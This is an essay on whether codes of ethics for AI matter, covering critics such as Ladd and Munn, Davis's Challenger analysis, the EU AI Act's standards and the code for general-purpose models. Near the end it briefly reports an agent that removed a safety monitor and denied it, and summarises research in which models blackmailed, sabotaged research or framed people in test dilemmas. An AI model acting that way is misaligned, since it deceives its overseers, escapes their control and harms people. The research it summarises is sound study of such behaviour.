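In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines, asked whether such texts affect decisions in AI, and concluded "No, most often not". He cites the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. He also cites an experiment in which seeing the ACM code made no significant difference to how software developers and students responded to ethical problems. He attributes the guidelines' weak influence to corporate incentives that reward speed, engineers' lack of ethics training and of power to raise concerns, and weak penalties for violating a code.

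Hagendorff also found that privacy, accountability and fairness, values for which engineers can offer technical solutions, each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines. Only one guideline discussed hidden costs such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data. Only two discussed protection for whistleblowers, which is a serious gap because outsiders often learn that a company has broken its own code only when an employee tells them.

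His evidence that the industry ignores its principles is weaker. He notes that guidelines call for diversity while about 80 per cent of professors at leading universities are men. But most of the 21 documents dated from 2018 or 2019, and a university's faculty changes little in a year or two. Even over a longer period, missing a goal would not show that the guideline had no effect, because the shortfall might have been larger without it.

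Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, attacks AI principles more broadly, calling them meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define words like "justice" to suit a product it has already designed. The oil and gas industry, for example, promotes its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. They are isolated because the industry and the education system around them mostly ignore ethics. Munn cites a survey of 12 Australian university curricula, which found that they covered professional conduct but not the wider good of society and the planet. They are toothless because violating them has no consequences. The AI advisory council that Google set up in 2019 could not veto projects, and Google dissolved it little more than a week later.

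The charge that codes are meaningless applies better to short lists of principles than to more detailed guidelines. One set contains over 70 requirements, including one on the trade-off between a system's performance and people's ability to explain its results. It advises that accuracy may matter more in health care, while explanation is crucial in policing because officers have to justify what they do. Such a requirement only has to be clear enough for someone to tell whether a company has met it, and need not prescribe a technical solution. But the company still decides what balance is appropriate, so a determined company can interpret even this requirement to suit itself.

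Defenders mostly concede that guidelines lack enforcement power and reply that enforcement is up to others, such as regulators. They answer criticism about company culture by pointing to guidelines that ask companies to consult affected groups and make it safe to report problems, but companies with bad cultures are the least likely to follow that advice.

Munn also thinks the principles do harm by using up money and expertise that could go to more effective work. He would rather see datasheets that record where training data came from, balanced datasets, independent checks, lawsuits and fines. But some of this work needs principles. One method he recommends has developers audit a product at each stage against their own organisation's principles, so time spent writing principles can also support auditing. His objection applies more strongly to later lists of principles, such as the eightieth,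 than to the first few.

### Codes as a way to put off law

Ben Wagner, one of the two writers on Quebec's bill, put the delay argument into the title of a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. In their later article, Delacroix and Wagner argue that while regulators take time to understand a new technology, powerful companies use that time to set up ethics boards and publish guidelines. The purpose, they write, is political, and boards that prevent or narrow regulation "will have done their job". In his essay, Wagner did not reject every voluntary scheme. His tests for a serious one include outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

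Floridi drew up a list of five abuses of ethics in 2019, only one of which directly concerns delay:

- Ethics shopping: a company picks from the many available codes whichever principles fit what it already does.
- Ethics bluewashing: a company makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is.
- Ethics lobbying: a company uses promises of self-regulation to delay, weaken or replace good legislation, or to avoid its enforcement.
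- Ethics dumping: an organisation moves research that would be unacceptable at home to a country with weaker rules, then brings back the results.
- Ethics shirking: an organisation does less ethical work wherever it expects less return from it.

A regulator would have to treat these practices differently. An independent audit might expose bluewashing, for instance, but would do little about lobbying, because a company can keep every promise in its code and still use the code to argue against a law.

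Many writers say that codes give legislators a reason not to act. Hagendorff cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo for this claim, and Mittelstadt cites both Calo and Hagendorff, so the repetition adds little independent evidence. Munn cites a different source, the European Commission official Paul Nemitz, who described the focus on ethics as a genius move by corporations because it deferred regulation. These are plausible judgements about what companies wanted, but none of them measures how long a code delayed any particular law. By 2019, some companies had also asked for regulation, with Microsoft calling for rules on face recognition and Facebook for rules on harmful content and privacy. Hagendorff considers such requests vague and gives Google's as his example.

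Also, delaying a law is harmful only if the law would have been good at the time. A legislature that waits may write a better statute, but people may suffer avoidable harm in the meantime. Anyone who argues that delay is harmful has to estimate, at least roughly, both the improvement and the harm.

Elettra Bietti, another legal scholar, warned in 2020 that the reaction against ethics washing could turn into "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss moral argument itself as a corporate trick. The warning matters for law as well as philosophy, because somebody has to argue that a practice is wrong before a legislature will ban it. Delacroix and Wagner similarly describe ethics as the "critical best friend" of regulation, since it concerns how people should live and can show that an existing law is unjust. They want professional bodies to develop standards with the public and punish members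 who break them, while legislation limits what the profession may decide for itself. Their example is British mental health tribunals, which include lay members when they review whether a patient's prolonged detention is justified. In their view, this supports doctors' judgement without simply deferring to it. They say explicitly that such bodies need robust regulation from above, so they are defending ethics but not unenforced codes.

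### The European expert group and the AI Act

The European Union is a good test of the delay argument because the Commission sponsored ethical guidelines and then proposed a binding law on the same subject. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to advise it on AI. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which were voluntary for companies, in April 2019.

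According to the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, 23 of the members came from companies, and lobbying associations brought industry's share to 26, or half. Four members were experts in ethics. One of these, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition and AI systems that conceal what they are.

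Metzinger says that industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The published guidelines use "concerns" and "tensions" instead. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) complained that no non-negotiable red lines remained and added that in some situations there may be no ethically acceptable trade-off. A few weeks later, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best document in the world on the subject.

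This account comes from people who lost the argument. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, supports Metzinger's criticism that industry used ethics debates "to buy time", but he is not neutral, because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out. Still, Pachl, who had a different background, gave a similar account, and anyone can check that the words "red lines" are missing from the guidelines. But industry was not behind every deletion. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, both academics in the group, threatened to leave if it stayed in, and the subject ended up in a footnote.

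Klöver and Fanta report that the group, which also had to advise the Commission on legislation, suspended those discussions in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. It still published its policy recommendations in June 2019, the Commission's deadline, so the guidelines evidently took time away from the work on law without delaying its result. The recommendations called for a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals, so industry did not keep every prohibition out of the group's advice, although it held half the seats.

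*AI in the EU* (Larsson, 2021) recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised to "put forward legislation" on AI in her first 100 days. Within that period, in February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper that set out options for discussion. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025.

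The Act took up much of the guidelines. Its preamble lists their seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. The guidelines said that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system decisively affects their lives, and the Act gives them a right to one for many decisions involving high-risk systems. The guidelines also recommended assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before developing it. Under the Act, public bodies and some companies must make such an assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. The Act dealt with Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines as follows:

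| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | No ban; the Act excludes purely military systems |
| Scoring of citizens | Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context harm to a person |
| Automated identification by face recognition | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people; other remote identification is mostly high-risk |
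| AI systems that conceal what they are | No ban; people must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |

Delacroix and Wagner feared that the guidelines would weaken fundamental rights. The December 2018 draft reduced these rights to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm", although freedom of expression, for instance, involves much more than a duty to avoid harm. The Act's assessments refer to the rights themselves, so the law does not seem to weaken them in the same way, at least in that provision.

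The sequence refutes the strongest version of the delay argument, that voluntary guidelines stop legislators from acting. The Commission proposed a law two years after the guidelines appeared, and the law included prohibitions even though the term "red lines" had been removed from the guidelines. Metzinger had thought this possible. In an excerpt from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that, realistically, only the next Commission could develop convincing red lines.

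The guidelines did not necessarily cause the law, and the EU might have passed a similar one even if the expert group had never met. The guidelines supplied vocabulary and some of the content, but von der Leyen had her own political reasons to promise legislation, and the Act takes much of its structure from older European rules on product safety. Later negotiators also made important changes, such as extending the Commission's proposed ban on social scoring to cover companies as well as public authorities.

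The sequence also does not rule out a shorter delay. If the Commission had started drafting a law in 2018 instead of appointing the group, Europe might have had one a year or two earlier. But Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, suggests that softer rules also came first because the field was growing so fast that research on its harms had to catch up before anyone could write effective regulation. A law adopted in 2021 would also have predated ChatGPT, which led the negotiators to add most of the rules for general-purpose models.

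Larsson's explanation fits some parts of the Act better than others. Legislators had good reason to wait before deciding how to test a high-risk system, because experts were still working that out. They needed much less research to ban social scoring. Metzinger and Bergmann had already put social scoring on their list when the guidelines were being drafted, yet the ban took effect nearly six years after the guidelines were published.

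## The case that ethics cannot be written into a code

Better enforcement would answer many of Mittelstadt's and Munn's complaints, but not John Ladd's. In the title of a 1980 essay, Ladd, an American philosopher, called the quest for a code of professional ethics "an intellectual and moral confusion". He thought that anyone who writes a code of ethics misunderstands what ethics is, and that a professional body makes the mistake worse by enforcing the code.

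### Ladd's objection

Ladd sees ethics as deliberation, in which people give reasons for thinking an action right or wrong, listen to objections and sometimes change their minds. In lawmaking, by contrast, an authority lays down a rule that people must obey whether or not the reasons persuade them. A committee that votes on a list of duties is making law, even if it calls the result ethics. According to *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), a teaching summary of his essay, "code of ethics" is an oxymoron because ethics requires people to judge for themselves, while a code assumes that somebody else may impose the rules.

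Ladd wrote that a professional society that attaches hearings and sanctions to its principles "automatically converts them into legal rules", and that its members then obey out of fear, whereas a moral person would act out of respect for the principle. By this reasoning, ACM's complaints procedure makes its code more effective but less ethical. Ladd's argument allows such rules as long as nobody mistakes them for ethics. Ethics is the means of judging rules and sometimes condemning them, so citing a rule cannot refute an ethical argument.

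Ladd also denied that professionals have a morality of their own. He argued that joining a profession does not exempt anyone from the duties everyone else has. On this view, a lawyer cannot excuse a lie by saying that the legal system is adversarial and each side is supposed to fight for its client.

He expected codes to have bad side effects too. They make professionals complacent, because they reduce ethics to a minimum that most members already meet, and they can make self-interest look respectable. The code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) used to forbid engineers to bid against one another on price. The society said the ban protected public safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that it violated antitrust law. Codes also draw attention to individual misconduct and away from what the profession does as a whole. The teaching summary gives the example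 of the engineers' disciplinary tribunal in Puerto Rico, which concentrates on bribes and conflicts of interest and pays less attention to how engineers influence which technologies society adopts and who bears the burdens. An AI company could likewise discipline an engineer for careless record-keeping without discussing whether it should build the product.

### Boddington's more moderate view

The philosopher Paula Boddington, who published a book on codes of ethics for AI in 2017, thinks that codes are useful but that people expect too much of them. In *Normative modes* (2020), her chapter in a handbook edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das, she argues that codes depend on wider social values, which may never be written into them. A medical code, for instance, covers consent and confidentiality but rests on the unstated assumptions that health is worth having and that patients should run their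 own lives. Doctors can usually leave these assumptions unexamined because most patients share them.

With AI, people more often dispute the assumptions themselves. A code for makers of care robots might require them to respect the user's dignity. But it may never state the idea of dignity needed to judge whether an old woman keeps more of hers when a machine washes her or when a stranger does.

In the University of Oxford guide to her project, Boddington also questions whether people can put ethics fully into words, let alone into instructions that staff across an organisation can understand. She argues that some very valuable things are hard to articulate, especially while technology is changing how people relate to one another. This is plausible but hard to test, because anyone who describes a clear example has already put part of it into words. A good nurse, for example, can often tell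 whether a patient wants company but probably could not write down the rule. A code can still require the hospital to give nurses enough time with each patient to notice.

Even when people can state a value in a code, they may follow the wording and miss its purpose. Boddington compares this to working to rule, in which employees do only what the rules require. Researchers who need an ethics board's approval may look for a lenient board. Hospital staff sometimes speak of "consenting the patient", as if the aim were a signature and not the patient's understanding. An AI company with a duty to disclose its system's limitations could put them on page 40 of a manual. Adding the word "prominently" to the code would help, but the company could still look for the least visible placement that counts as prominent.

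Boddington's worry about complacency differs slightly from Ladd's. Managers who have published a code may feel that they have finished with ethics, and their staff may conclude that it is somebody else's job. She accepts that an organisation can have good reasons to make named people responsible for particular issues, because otherwise everyone may leave those issues to someone else. The guide does not measure how often codes make people complacent.

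Boddington's most striking example is Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Enron had an inspiring code of ethics, which its executives ignored, and tens of thousands of people lost their livelihoods. In 1999 its board had even waived the company's conduct rules so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron. In a worse example, from medicine, the German interior ministry issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent for experiments on human beings, and about a decade later German doctors carried out the experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code. Both cases support Boddington's claim that a code is useless without a culture that supports it. But they are poor evidence that ethics cannot be put into words, because the rules on conflicts of interest and consent were clear enough and people set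 them aside.

Boddington's final concern is that values change. Organisations have to revise their codes as they learn more, but they may also relax them in small steps until they permit something nobody would have accepted at the start. She allows that people sometimes accept the new rules for good reasons, and recommends inviting sceptics into the discussion and studying the history of earlier rules. AI makes revisions harder to judge because it may alter the values people use to judge them. Adults who have confided in chatbots since childhood, for example, may not see why a code should discourage it, and it will be hard to tell whether they have outgrown a prejudice or lost something their parents valued.

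### Davis and the Challenger launch

Michael Davis, an American philosopher, made the strongest reply to Ladd in 1991, when he argued that a professional code is an agreement among colleagues. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) develops the argument using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

By the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. The joints in the boosters were sealed by O-rings, which had eroded on earlier flights, most severely on the coldest one. The forecast was close to freezing, and Thiokol had done almost no tests below 40°F (about 4°C). Officials at the Space Center, who would not launch without Thiokol's approval, were "appalled" by the evidence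 for the recommendation and urged the company to reconsider.

Lund at first repeated his objections. Then his boss, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind and approved the launch. An O-ring failed, and all seven astronauts died. The university textbook *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* uses Mason's remark as a starting point for thinking about engineering and ethics.

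Luegenbiehl and Davis ask what Lund did wrong, given only what he knew that night. Ordinary morality lets people give some priority to themselves and those close to them. A parent who drives a child to school instead of using the bus slightly raises the risk that someone will die on the road, and nobody blames the parent. Mason could have said that Lund was likewise entitled to weigh the risk to others against both men's jobs and Thiokol's future.

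Their answer is that engineers have agreed not to weigh things in this way. Without such an agreement, an engineer who objected to a profitable but dangerous order would have only her personal scruples to cite. Her employer could treat them as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and replace her with someone without such scruples. She would lose her job without making anyone safer. But if engineers generally put public safety first, her replacement would object too, and the employer would have less reason to replace her. The code sets out what engineers can expect of one another, so that each can do the right thing without being undercut by the rest. Competing companies face a similar problem.

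Lund may never have promised to follow any code. Davis thinks Lund was bound anyway, because he had claimed to be an engineer and benefited from other engineers' restraint. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Davis writes that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise" as a defence. Nor could Lund make an exception for himself, because he would have had to cite his own career or his company's profits, and if every engineer could do that, the agreement would protect nobody.

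The argument works only if engineers generally act in this way. Otherwise, Luegenbiehl and Davis admit, the code is a "dead letter" and Lund has no professional reason to follow it. They take the unanimous recommendation against launching as a sign that engineers did follow the code. This is weak evidence, since anyone who thought a launch might kill seven people had reason to oppose it even without a code. The condition is also hard to meet in AI, where developers come from many disciplines and mostly need no licence, so an engineer who refuses to release an untested model cannot count on the next engineer to refuse as well.

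### What survives of Ladd's objection

Davis shows that engineers can have good reasons of their own to want a rule that binds them all, and that they can argue about it and amend it, so a code need not be imposed from above. He also explains how professionals can have special duties without a special moral status. Everyone has a duty to keep to fair arrangements that they benefit from, and different arrangements create different duties. British motorists, for example, have to drive on the left, but this doesn't mean they have a separate morality.

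Ladd's point about punishment is also wrong, at least as a general rule. A driver may slow down outside a school both to avoid a fine and to protect the children. Penalties can even support Davis's agreement, by assuring people who want to behave well that others will not gain from behaving badly.

But Ladd was right that a code cannot justify itself. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's first professional obligation. Its duties to the public were mostly to inform people accurately about engineering. Under that code, Mason would have had the stronger argument. Engineers later put the public first because they came to think the old priorities were wrong, and they could not have learned that from the code.

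The ban on competitive bidding is a harder case for Davis. It stopped engineers from undercutting one another, which is just what he says a code is for, but it did so at customers' expense. He can answer that a code binds only if rational people, including engineers as members of the public, would support its content. That is a good answer, but applying the test requires the open reflection that Ladd called ethics. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, observed that Davis judges engineering largely by codes that engineers wrote for themselves, and thought that this led, perhaps inevitably, to conflicting results.

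Luegenbiehl and Davis's interpretation of the codes also supports Ladd's view. The three main American engineering codes they examine all protect the safety of the "public", but none makes clear whether this includes the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. If a danger to the public must threaten everyone more or less equally, a danger to a few people never counts. If a danger to anyone at all is enough, engineers could hardly build an aeroplane or a tunnel. Luegenbiehl and Davis decide that the public means people who lack the knowledge or time to protect themselves. By this definition, the astronauts were not part of the public with respect to the ice on the boosters, because they knew about it and could have refused to fly. They were part of the public with respect to the O-rings, because they did not know about that danger. Lund should therefore have either refused his approval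 or insisted that somebody brief the astronauts and let them decide.

This is a sensible reading, but Luegenbiehl and Davis reached it by asking what a rational engineer would want all engineers to do, not from the words of the codes. Better drafting would have helped. The NSPE's 1954 code made engineers responsible for guarding against dangers to life in their work, with no mention of the public, and Luegenbiehl and Davis think it would have made Lund's duty clear. The later code defined safety partly by "accepted standards", and there were none for O-rings used in this way. Codes for AI often have the same problem, because they have to cover systems built after the codes were written.

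### Three senses of ethical weight

Someone who says that a code has ethical weight may mean that it gives people a reason to act, that it creates an obligation, or that it settles what is right. These are different claims. A friend's request to borrow a car is a reason to lend it, but usually not an obligation. A promise creates an obligation, but a promise to lend the car for a burglary does not make the burglary right. The table applies this distinction to the three philosophers, though it is not their own.

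| Can a code... | Ladd | Boddington | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| give a reason to act? | Only by reminding people of reasons they already had | Yes, if the organisation's culture supports it | Yes, if colleagues generally follow it |
| create an obligation? | No; professionals have the same duties as everyone else | Probably, but keeping to the letter may not fulfil it | Yes, out of fairness to colleagues |
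| settle what is right? | No | No | No, but a sound code is strong evidence |

Davis has the better case on reasons and obligations wherever a real practice exists. He comes closest to disagreeing with the others about what is right. Luegenbiehl and Davis tell engineers that they have "almost certainly" misread a code if it seems to require something immoral. But they accept that sometimes every option is wrong, and then they advise doing the least harm.

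An AI developer can be obliged to follow a code that requires fairness and still not know what to do, for example because two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. She should not ignore the code, but she has to use her own judgment to decide how to apply it.

### Codes written for AI models

AI companies now also write codes for their models, and have had to decide how much to leave to the model's judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its code, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. The company also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*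 (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text on letter and spirit, which warns against two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what people really want takes the choice away from them. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of his later view as a decision he has already made.

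OpenAI still relies on rules as well as judgement, however. It keeps its firmest prohibitions and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is still a set of rules for action, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

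Anthropic has gone further towards describing a character. The earlier constitution for its model Claude focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values the company wants Claude to have and, according to Anthropic, explains the reasons for them. An essay in Lawfare calls the project an attempt "to build a person".

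In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a model behaves better when its training examples include ethical reasons. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. An older Claude model initially did something of this kind 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

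The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but they matched the effect of 28 times as much text made up of test-like cases. The model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

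These results fit Boddington's worry about the letter of a code, since a model that had learned only what to do in certain cases did not reliably behave well in others. They are weaker evidence about how to write a code, because Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training material and did not compare a list of rules with a statement of values. They also worked with their own company's models, and they acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. The results do not answer Ladd's argument either. Anthropic chose the values and treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so training a model to follow it more consistently does not show that the values are right.

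Engineers might apply a code better in unfamiliar cases if they learned it through reasons and difficult examples, but the experiments at most make this an idea worth testing. A test could use the opinions that the NSPE's ethics board publishes in answer to members' questions. About 200 of these opinions had been collected in book form by the time Luegenbiehl and Davis were writing. But a company can keep training a model until its behaviour changes, whereas an engineer may read a code once and then spend years under pressure from employers and clients. Lund already understood why the launch was dangerous and had argued against it that evening, but he needed someone to back him when Mason told him to change hats.

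## The case for tying codes and standards to law

A statute might have given Lund that support. If the law had forbidden launches in conditions for which nobody had tested the boosters, he could have told Mason that neither of them had a choice. But legislators do not know how a rubber seal behaves near freezing, so engineers would still have had to decide what counted as an adequate test. People who want to tie codes and standards to law therefore want the legislature to decide what to protect and penalise those who fail to protect it, while specialists write the detailed requirements. Lawyers call this co-regulation.

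Tying codes to law could give them the sanctions that Mittelstadt and Munn found missing. It also provides the assurance on which Davis's defence of codes depends, since a company that spends money on safety can expect its competitors to face the same duty.

Toy safety shows how well tying standards to law can work. EU law requires loose parts of toys for children under three to be too big to swallow or inhale. The European toy standard describes a small cylinder, roughly as wide as a toddler's throat, and any part that fits inside it fails. Legislators did not have to debate the diameter, and a manufacturer can run the test in seconds. For AI, legislators have written the general requirements, but specialists are still working out how to test whether a system meets them.

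### From a legal requirement to a harmonised standard

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985, under a policy it calls the New Approach. Until then, its product laws often contained the technical details, and ministers usually had to agree on them unanimously. Under the New Approach, legislation sets only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the rest, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

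Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to run a quality management system. Once these duties take effect, they bind companies whether or not a standard exists, and following a standard is only one way to meet them.

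The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the standards bodies. In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. It replaced the request in June 2025 to match the Act's final text. The two bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026.

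JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, who attend meetings and explain what the Act means but do not write the text or vote on it. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. It can still warn the drafters of problems early, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the existing drafts.

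A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025, after both deadlines had passed, CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Skipping the formal vote saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text after the drafters have revised it.

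Adoption gives a standard no special legal status. Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt one that was blank or plain wrong. The Commission therefore assesses each standard against the Act, using an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's provisions. It has often relied on outside consultants for other products, and drafts commonly failed at this late stage. It has decided to use its own staff for AI. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, the EU's legal gazette. This step is called citation.

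Citation creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof. If a company follows the standard, a public authority that thinks the company has broken the law must prove it. A company may comply in some other way, but then it must show that it complies. According to the European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, the presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

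For some companies, cited standards directly affect whether they can assess their own compliance, which is cheaper than an outside assessment. A provider of high-risk biometric systems may assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If it has not, or if none exist, an outside body must do the assessment. The Act has a similar rule for products covered by laws that let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves. If such a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer keeps that option only if standards or their official substitutes cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

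A standard can also lose its status. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard does not fully satisfy the essential requirements, it can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Public authorities therefore have some control before and after a standard is written, but rather little while private experts are writing it. The Court of Justice has told the Commission to monitor that work closely, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about it.

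### EN 18286, the first to get through

By October 2026, only one standard had completed the full procedure for the AI Act: EN 18286, which sets out a quality management system for providers. Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that the draft was circulating for comment in autumn 2025; the enquiry opened on 30 October. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. This was almost three and a half years after the original request.

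The legal effect of EN 18286 is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it announces that the standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must include. Among them are procedures for testing the AI system, managing data, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents, and a framework setting out what managers and staff are each accountable for.

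Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it follows EN 18286, it will have a written procedure for examining its training data, a record of each examination and a named person responsible for the work. An inspector who doubts that these arrangements satisfy Article 17 has to prove that they don't. But Article 10 also requires the data to be sufficiently representative, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither requirement has a cited standard yet, so the company has to persuade the authorities itself that it meets them. Following EN 18286 would not be a defence if the software marked down women who have taken maternity leave.

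The European consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts helped write the standard, is more hopeful. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes the translation of legal requirements into verifiable processes and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. ANEC is right about the verifiable processes, but the stronger safeguards depend on standards that are still missing.

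The Commission could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that many companies know, but it decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not fit the system that Article 17 requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with objectives it largely sets for itself, whereas Article 17 requires the provider to organise itself around compliance with the Act.

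### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, depart from the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal lists no suitable harmonised standard and none is likely within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the Commission's text.

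A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that uses its own solution instead must justify it as at least equivalent. If the EU's Official Journal later cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the matching parts of its specification, so the Commission's specifications are a stopgap under the Act.

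The Commission's power to take over from the standards bodies is useful partly as a threat. Experts who spend too long defending their employers' preferred wording risk having officials write the rules instead. The threat works only if the experts believe the officials could do the job, and the Commission has never had nearly as many engineers as the standards bodies can draw on.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

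By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies can instead use a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants contributed.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form on which a company documents its model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. The copyright chapter commits a company to respect website owners' machine-readable instructions not to copy their content, and to give rights holders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, evaluate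 its models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. In effect, it gives companies a duty to a regulator to have a frontier safety policy, which they could otherwise choose whether to publish.

The code is much more specific than the Act, which requires these companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code's Commitment 8 also requires them to decide who inside the company oversees those risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the owners, and who gives assurance that the arrangement works. They must then provide these people with staff, money, information and computing power. Even this wording left room for doubt, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses it at length and offers companies a checklist.

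The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were also absent. Declining to sign does not exempt a company from the Act, which applies to every provider that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU.

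Signing the code brings less than some people expected. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written while the code was still a draft, assumed that signatories would gain a presumption of conformity once the code had official approval. It also said the Commission would have a powerful way to put pressure on companies that refused to sign, because it could declare the code generally valid throughout the EU. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act.

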